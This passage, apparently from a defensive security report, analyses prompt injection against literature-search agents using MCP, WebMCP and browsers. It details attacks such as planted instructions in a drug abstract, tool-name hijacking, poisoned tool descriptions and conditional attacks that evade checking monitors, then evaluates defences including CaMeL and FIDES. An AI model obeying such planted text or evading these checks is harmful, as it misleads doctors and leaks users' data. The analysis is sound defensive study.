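*ProbeID* (2026) tested a defence against such changes. The defence sends a tool test calls, compares the responses with earlier ones and blocks the tool if they differ too much. In 16 tasks with tools that had changed for the worse, 93 of 1,476 calls (6.3%) were corrupted without the defence and 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) with it.

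This check would be harder to use on a literature search, because an honest server's results change whenever someone publishes a new paper. The ProbeID study found the same problem on a small scale. Over several weeks, seven tools on ordinary servers, including one that reported the current weather, began to give different responses although the servers' version numbers stayed the same.

Registries don't reveal such changes either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers in an MCP registry. The registry records changes to a server's description, software packages and web address, but it doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so a reviewer who relied on it couldn't see that a tool's description had changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked registry descriptions for 89 days and notes that nobody has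 measured how often the live tools change.

Under the protocol, a server may change its list of tools over time and should notify any client that has asked for updates. But notifying the client isn't the same as asking the user to approve the change, and a dishonest server can skip the notice.

### Several servers in one conversation

That attack succeeded even though the genuine WhatsApp server worked correctly, because the descriptions and results from both servers went into the same model's input, and the model could call either server's tools. Shaikh and Montaruli's agents also had a benign and a malicious server, so their 22.9% partly measures this risk. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks that spread between servers were among the most successful, although their figures have serious problems.

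*MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes attacks that combine several legitimate tools, so the attacker doesn't need a malicious server. Suppose the doctor connects the agent to a literature server and an email server, both legitimate. The literature server returns the drug X abstract with the planted sentence, which instructs the agent to send a message through the email server.

Adding servers can therefore bring back the risks of a logged-in browser. A doctor who connects an email account, a calendar and a folder of patient records through MCP servers gives the agent much the same powers it had in that browser.

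### Stored credentials

Many MCP servers require a bearer token, a string that gives access to whoever holds it. The client has to store the token, and a thief who copies it can pose as the doctor to use the server. According to the NSA, MCP makes authorisation optional and doesn't specify how to renew or revoke tokens, so some implementations may leave stolen tokens working for a long time.

How much this matters depends on what the token gives access to. A key to a public literature database lets a thief search for papers, which anyone can do, and perhaps use up the doctor's quota. A token for a mailbox is far more valuable. Shaikh and Montaruli's attackers mainly tried to steal files containing passwords and other secrets, so a token in an ordinary file would be at risk if the agent could also read files.

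A logged-in browser also stores credentials, as cookies that keep the doctor logged in to each website. Replacing that browser with one literature server reduces the total value of the stored credentials, but replacing a plain downloader with the server may increase it.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The specification of 28 July 2026 removed some of these risks and made developers responsible for others. In earlier versions, a server could issue a session ID, which the client sent with every request. Anyone who stole the ID could impersonate the client. The revision removes this risk by abolishing sessions. It also tightens login rules and stops servers from sending unexpected prompts, according to *The New MCP Specification*, an article by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai.

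Those prompts haven't disappeared entirely. As Model Context Protocol explained before the release, a server may now ask the user for something only while handling a request from the client. This was previously only a recommendation. But a malicious server can wait until the agent calls one of its tools. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server responds to a tool call by asking for the user's GitHub username and sending a question to the user's model in the same message. The revision deprecates the feature that lets servers send prompts to the model, but the feature will keep working for at least a year.

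Another new rule in the Model Context Protocol's list of changes says that a client must record which authorisation server issued each stored credential and must never use that credential with a different server. This makes it harder for a malicious service to collect credentials meant for a legitimate one.

Without sessions, a server needs another way to keep information from earlier calls. It can send the client a string containing that information, which the client should return unchanged with its next request. The client could tamper with the string, so the server must treat it as though an attacker had written it. If the string affects what the user may do, the server has to protect it with a cryptographic check. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the specification leaves the choice of method to each developer.

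The server can also give the model an ID, called a handle, to use in later calls. Kale, a software developer, warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that a prompt injection could steal a handle, because it is just text in the conversation. According to the specification, servers that require a login are to check the user's permissions on every call, so a stolen handle shouldn't be enough by itself. On a server with no login, though, the handle works like a password. Kale reports no tests of the attack. For a read-only search of public papers, a thief would gain very little from a handle to someone's search results.

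Two other additions matter more for a literature agent. The first lets a server ask the client to copy particular arguments into the headers of a web request, where computers along the route may be able to read them. The specification warns developers not to do this with sensitive arguments, but a developer might not realise that a doctor's search terms can reveal a patient's illness.

The revision also makes MCP Apps an official extension, which could bring back the page scripts that MCP seemed to have removed. MCP Apps are small web pages, such as a form or a document viewer, that a server sends for the client to display. If a literature server didn't encode the abstracts it put into such a page, a script in an abstract would run in the doctor's application. The client must run the page in a sandbox, which limits the damage, but Zavodchik and colleagues warn that a script could still show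 a fake form or steal whatever was visible in the panel.

The attack surface is growing in the servers that developers build with MCP's new features, though SecurityWeek fairly notes that the protocol itself isn't becoming more vulnerable. A simple literature server doesn't need most of those features. The old risks will take time to disappear because many servers still use the older version of the protocol. The revision also doesn't change the risk from instructions planted in an abstract.

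### Websites that offer tools to browser agents

WebMCP combines MCP and browsing by letting a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A publisher could provide a search tool instead of making the agent click through menus. The agent gets structured results, but it is still in a browser where the doctor may be logged in to accounts, on a page that may run scripts from advertisers and other companies.

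Chrome's guidance warns of two ways to attack such an agent. A malicious website can hide instructions in its tool definitions, and an honest one can return hostile text written by other people, such as comments. An abstract returned by a publisher's website would fall into the second category.

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious script on an otherwise legitimate page could do. One of their four tasks was to search for articles on AI safety and save the most relevant one. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool and sent it data from the task.

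| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agent still completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered a tool under the real tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Removed the real tool and took its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Added a tool whose description told agents to call it | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Hid that instruction in a description of 1,203 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

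Taking over a tool's name almost always worked, because the model could not detect that the tool had changed. But the agent then usually failed to finish its task, so the user might notice that something was wrong. Attacks through tool descriptions worked less often but were harder to notice, because the agent usually still completed its task.

In another test, a read-only label misled the agents. They never called an extra tool with a neutral description, but when Lee and colleagues marked the same tool as read-only, GPT-5.4 called it in 60% of runs and the other two models called it in every run. Chrome advises agent developers to assume that a tool can change things unless its description or read-only label clearly indicates otherwise, but an attacker can put that label on any tool.

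Lee and colleagues didn't test the same script against an agent that clicked through the page, so these results don't show that WebMCP is more dangerous than ordinary browsing. An attacker who can run scripts on a page where the doctor is logged in can already do a lot of damage without tools. A separate literature server avoids this problem because it doesn't share a page with anyone's scripts.

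### When the agent still needs the PDF

A literature server often can't supply the whole paper and may return a link instead, as DeepXiv-SDK does. If the agent also has a browser, it can open the link and read the PDF there, which exposes it again to the white text, the metadata and the publisher's page.

This doesn't have to happen often to matter. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent needs the PDF of any one paper, and let $n$ be the number of papers it reads. If the papers are independent, the probability that it opens at least one PDF is

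$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each of ten papers has an independent 20% chance of bypassing the server, about 89% of the agent's ten-paper summaries would rely on at least one file that bypassed it.

An attacker can also use an MCP record to send the agent back to the browser. An attacker who writes the drug X preprint could end the abstract by stating that the full safety data are in the PDF, or on a website whose address the attacker supplies. This doesn't look like an attack, since many honest abstracts have similar links, and a careful agent has a good reason to follow the link.

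By Manadhata and colleagues' measure, an agent with both a browser and a literature server has the attack surface of the browser plus that of the server, even if it rarely uses the browser. It is exposed to page scripts and logged-in sessions as well as to poisoned tool descriptions. Adding MCP to a browser agent may reduce the number of hostile pages it reads, but the attack surface shrinks only if the developer removes the browser.

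If the agent falls back on the plain downloader, the risks from hidden text and flaws in PDF software return, but the agent still can't reach the doctor's accounts. The downloader has to refuse addresses outside the archive, so it would reject many genuine papers. DOI links, for example, redirect the reader to wherever the paper is now, which may be outside the archive. If a developer relaxes the rule to let these papers through, the agent can also follow an author's link to any website the author chooses.

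## What would make a structured layer a reliable filter?

Narrowing an agent's tools limits the harm a planted instruction can do, but the instruction in the drug X abstract still reaches the model. To block it, a developer has to put a filter between the paper and the model. The weakest filters look for suspicious text and remove it. Stronger ones restrict what any text from a paper can influence, so they don't need to recognise an attack.

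### Checking the file before flattening it

Hidden text is the easiest to filter. A literature service can compare the OCR text of each page with the text extracted from the PDF, as PhantomLint does, and any extra words in the extracted text were probably invisible on the page. The service has to make this comparison before it flattens the file, but it can delete invisible Unicode characters at any stage.

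A detector can also check the file itself for signs of hidden text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested this in July 2026 with CrackedPDFs, a collection of 29,322 one-page PDFs. They generated 4,983 harmless documents, such as memos, invoices and course handouts, and made altered copies. They hid an instruction in 9,774 of the PDFs, for example in white or tiny type, off the page, or in an invisible drawing mode. The rest were harmless, but many came from the same base documents as the files with hidden instructions, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a template.

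Their own detector uses both the PDF's drawing commands and its words. On 2,919 PDFs not used in its training, it found 971 of the 973 hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. Meta's PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, found about a quarter of the instructions. Detectors that received only the drawing commands also did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.96 for the combined detector. The comparison with PromptGuard is a little unfair, because it is a general-purpose detector, while the combined one was trained on files from the same generator as the test files.

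A simple detector based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted the result because they found that the detector relied on markers their own software had added.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real archive, where hidden instructions are much rarer than in this test. If one paper in 1,000 contained them, an archive of 100,000 papers would have 100 such papers. At the same error rate as in the test, the combined detector would find nearly all of these but also flag about 4,000 harmless papers, so the service's staff would have to check roughly 40 harmless papers for each one with hidden instructions.

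The detector also did poorly on some hiding methods missing from its training data. One was the acrostic, which spells out a message through the letters of other words. The detector rated the file with the acrostic as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results don't cover scanned documents, real-world PDFs or attackers who adapt.

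### Marking and rewriting visible text

None of these checks would catch the planted sentence in the abstract, because it isn't hidden. A developer could instead leave the sentence in and tell the model to treat all outside text only as data. Chrome for Developers recommends this method, known as spotlighting, in which the developer also puts special markers around the text or converts it to Base64, an encoding that makes it about a third longer. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can copy it into the abstract, so that the text after it appears to be outside the untrusted section.

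Another option is to rewrite the document, as Pai (2026) does in *PARSE*, with a system that tries to remove instructions and keep facts. A model first scores how directive the document's language is. If the score is low, the system simply paraphrases the document. Otherwise, the model lists the document's facts and rates how likely each sentence is to be an injection. A stronger model then rewrites the suspicious sentences but must keep all the listed facts, and another model call checks that they are still there.

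Pai tested the system on 122 real documents, including 23 PubMed abstracts of randomised trials and 25 computer science abstracts from arXiv. Each contained a planted instruction that imitated the document's professional style. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 25.4% of the time without a defence and 15.6% with PARSE, while the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 91.8% to 86.9%. The drop in successful attacks was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of defences tested. On the PubMed and arXiv abstracts, successful attacks fell only from 11 to 9 out of 48.

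Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate to 18.9% with no loss of usefulness, so PARSE's extra model calls added very little benefit. Simple paraphrasing barely changed how often attacks succeeded and reduced the share of tasks completed to 82.8%. This is worrying for PARSE too, because 59% of the documents received only the simple paraphrase.

Medical papers are difficult for any such system because legitimate ones often include instructions for doctors. A rewriter that softens "patients should stop taking drug X before surgery" removes information the doctor needs.

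### Extracting only the data the agent needs

A tool often returns much more text than the agent needs. An agent looking for an email address, for instance, doesn't need the notes field in the same contact record. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a two-module filter based on this observation.

The module called ParseData works in two steps:

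1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the module asks a model what data to expect, what format the data should have and what logical limits apply. A year, for example, should have four digits and not be in the future.
2. When the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the agent receives the extract instead of the original result.

This doesn't help when the agent needs a long piece of text, such as an email to summarise. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a module called CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module either rejects the text or prompts the model to delete the part that caused the call.

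They tested the filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. The table gives the results for ParseData followed by CheckTool against the most effective of their three attacks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, both modules |
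|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 62% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 84% | 45% |

The filter stopped nearly all the attacks, but with it Qwen completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning made more mistakes in CheckTool, because they mistook normal data for an attack and deleted it. A literature agent could easily run into this problem. If an honest abstract mentions a larger follow-up trial, a model has good reason to search for it, and CheckTool would treat that search as a sign of an attack.

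The filter would also miss the attack that matters most for drug X, an instruction in the abstract to describe the drug as effective. The agent needs the abstract, so ParseData would probably return it. The instruction doesn't trigger a tool call, so CheckTool would let it through.

The extracting model can also be misled, because it reads the same hostile text. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and the tool's result contains a false email address for that doctor. The address has the right format and the agent calls the right tool, so neither module detects a problem. A false number of participants in a paper would pass the same way.

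### When attackers adapt

Yu and colleagues used three fixed attacks that predate their filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users seeking forbidden answers from a model. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

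They used automated attacks, which scored each attempt and used the score to revise the text, and a public contest with more than 500 participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on the prompt injection defences. It leaves out one detector, which they scored differently.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
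| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | A later version of SecAlign's training | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Model Armor and Protect AI's detector | Flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

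Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to about 1%, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2%. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so they didn't look like attacks.

CheckTool may share MELON's weakness. Both give the model the outside text without the user's request and check whether it still tries to act. Attackers beat MELON by making the attack conditional, so that the model behaved well during the check and carried out the attack in the real run. Nobody seems to have tried this on CheckTool, but there is no obvious reason it wouldn't work.

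Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when the target was a detector, access to its confidence score. A preprint's author wouldn't see that score from a doctor's agent, but could download several of these detectors for free and practise on them. The contest suggests that automated attacks also miss some weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using because they stop crude attacks with little computing power, and most of the instructions found in papers so far have been crude.

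Work from 2026 mostly supports this. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) tested current defences on agents in interactive settings and found the defences vulnerable. Detectors that use the model's internal activity did better, but developers who use a closed model can't build them. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) does not treat a low success rate for fixed attacks as evidence of robustness, even in its own results.

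The most encouraging result comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained models against a simulated attacker rewarded for inventing varied attacks, so the models saw many more strategies than in earlier training. Six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one model and 3.75% against the other, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time. This is a big improvement, though the defenders chose the attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests can show that a defence is broken but can't prove it is sound.

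### Fields that can't hold an instruction

A field with a closed type accepts only numbers, dates, identifiers or choices from a fixed list. It works as a filter because none of the values it allows is an instruction.

Suppose a literature tool reports each study's design as one of five options: randomised trial, other trial, observational study, case report or review. An attacker who completely controls this field can still only pick one of the five. The most information the field can carry is

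$$\log_2 5 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}.$$

A 250-word abstract could hold up to $250 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 2{,}500$ bits even if its author could use only 1,000 different words. That is enough for any instruction an attacker wants to give.

Numbers need limits too, because a long enough number can encode a sentence. A participant count capped at 100,000 carries about 17 bits, too few to encode a sentence. A PubMed ID is also a short number, but a DOI can contain words, so a cautious developer would keep DOIs away from the model and let ordinary software add them to the finished answer.

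Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents on this principle in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In each, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in a form that accepts only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. A second model, which can take actions, sees only the form. The form also limits the length of lists, so an attacker can't spell out a message one number at a time.

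| Task | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, closed types | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, closed types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The tests used only one fixed attack for each task, but the zeros follow from the design, and the tests only confirm them. How much performance an agent loses depends on the task. A meeting time can be picked from a list of options, so the scheduling agent lost nothing. Bug reports explain problems in prose, and the agent that couldn't read them fixed about a third fewer bugs.

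A literature server could offer closed types through MCP by declaring them in its output schema. It would also have to forbid extra fields and leave the abstract out of the `content` field, because the schema doesn't cover that field.

### A well-typed value can still be false

A table in the drug X preprint reports a benefit that the trial did not find. A reading model that fills in the form faithfully from that table will enter "benefit" as the direction of the effect, and the value will pass every check. A planted instruction could also cause the model to choose "benefit" when the paper's own results show none. Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent misinformation of this kind.

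Closed types can at least stop one paper from affecting how the agent treats another. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss a close parallel, a system that screens job applicants' CVs. If one model reads all the CVs together, a candidate can hide an instruction to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. They suggest having a separate model with no tools score each CV against fixed criteria, and having ordinary software rank the scores. A dishonest candidate can still inflate their own score but can't change anyone else's.

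The same design would work for trials of drug X. If 30 papers each go to a separate reader and software counts the answers, one dishonest preprint changes the count by one. The software could also take the median, as Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent does with the scores it gives product reviews, so that one extreme value has little effect. Neither method helps much if the attacker posts ten preprints under different names, which takes only a little more effort on an open server than posting one.

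### A planner that never reads the paper

The dual-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, also separates the model that reads from the model that acts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Unlike Jacob and colleagues' reader, it may write ordinary prose. Software stores this prose in a variable, which the privileged model can use in commands to the software without seeing its contents.

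CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, develops this into a full system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a doctor who wants a summary of the evidence on drug X sent to a colleague, the plan might look like this:

```
papers = search_papers("drug X trial")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise the evidence", papers)
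send_email("colleague@hospital.example", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The planted sentence in the abstract reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search, send or open anything. The sentence can change the text stored in `summary`, but it can't add a fourth line to the program or change the address in the third.

In some tasks, a tool call's argument has to come from untrusted text, such as an address that the quarantined model finds in a message. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. An ordinary sandbox doesn't do this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, so a planted instruction can still make the agent send out private data in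 a normal-looking message.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks. Nasr and colleagues didn't include CaMeL among their 12 defences. Five of their 14 authors also helped design it, so an attack by an independent team would be useful.

Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the plan before any tool runs. Their software maps everything the plan could do and tests the map against rules, such as a ban on sending messages to a recipient whose address came from untrusted text. A developer could write a similar rule against opening web addresses found in papers. If the plan breaks a rule, the software shows the privileged model how the plan breaks it, and the model tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

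For a literature agent, the main drawback is lost flexibility. A good researcher reads a few papers and then decides what to look for next. A planner that never sees the papers can't detect that three of them cite the same large trial and then search for that trial.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control can partly avoid this problem. It gives every piece of data a label, and anything made from several pieces takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that uses two kinds of label.

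An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. The doctor's request is trusted and an abstract is untrusted, so a text based on both is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If set $A$ may read a patient's notes and set $B$ may read a paper, then only the people in $A \cap B$ may read a text based on both. Everyone may read an open-access paper, so only the people in $A$ may read a summary that draws on both the paper and the notes.

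FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One policy blocks any consequential action that untrusted text has influenced. Another blocks any call that would send data to someone not on the list of permitted readers. The second policy could stop an agent from putting a patient's details into its search terms.

However, once the planner reads one abstract, everything it does afterwards is labeled untrusted, and the policy blocks most of its useful actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the reason for combining labels with the dual-model pattern. FIDES puts a tool's result into a variable only if reading it would make the planner's label more restrictive, so the planner still sees all other results.

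The planner can query the quarantined model about a hidden text and limit the answer to a fixed set of values. For example, it can check whether a paper cites a larger trial of the same drug and get back only true or false. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a developer can write a policy that lets a true-or-false answer influence an action even though it came from untrusted text. The attacker then controls a single bit, which is enough to cause a pointless search but not to choose what the agent searches for.

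With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when they used OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, attacks worked on FIDES as well, so the protection comes from the checks, not from the model. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still work out something about the private data it has read.

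### Safe actions and false summaries

All these designs protect the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's reply to the user as harmless, so their policies don't check it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the same limit with an agent that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can rewrite the whole message, though it can't change the recipient.

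The drug X summary has the same weakness. In the CaMeL plan above, the quarantined model reads the planted sentence along with all the legitimate abstracts, and its summary may describe the drug as a proven success. If it does, the interpreter will send the false summary to the intended recipient.

CaMeL and FIDES are less valuable for a simple literature agent than their test results suggest. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that today's agents can normally call any of their tools at any time, even after reading an attacker's text. But an agent that can only search and read public papers already gets most of the same protection from its read-only permissions, without a second model. The more elaborate designs become worthwhile when the agent can also access the doctor's mailbox or patient records.

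A developer can limit the damage to the summary by giving each paper to a separate quarantined model, as in the CV system. The planted sentence then affects only the account of its own paper. But a model still has to combine the accounts into one text, and if they are in prose, one of them can pass an instruction to that model. Replacing the prose with closed types would block the instruction but make the summary much poorer.

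### What a summary needs from the prose

Besides the number of trials and the direction of their results, a doctor who asks about drug X may want to know why a fifth of the patients dropped out, whether the comparison group got a fair dose, or what the researchers think went wrong. The answers are in the papers' prose. A developer could add a field for each question, but a list of side effects drawn up in advance can't include one that nobody expected.

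A literature agent can still use closed types for part of its work. It could choose papers by year, design, number of participants and peer-review status, using only fields that hold no free text. Ordinary software could put these facts in a table. If the peer-review status came from the database instead of the paper, the author could not control it. A model without tools could write the summary from the abstracts, and the application could label the summary as text that strangers may have influenced.

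Quotations would make such a summary easier to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot for medicine leaflets in which the model only picks out the relevant passages and software displays them unchanged. Every word on the screen then comes from the leaflet, although a manipulated model could still leave out a warning. If an agent did this with papers, the doctor would see the sentence planted in the drug X abstract word for word, and might well question why it was there.
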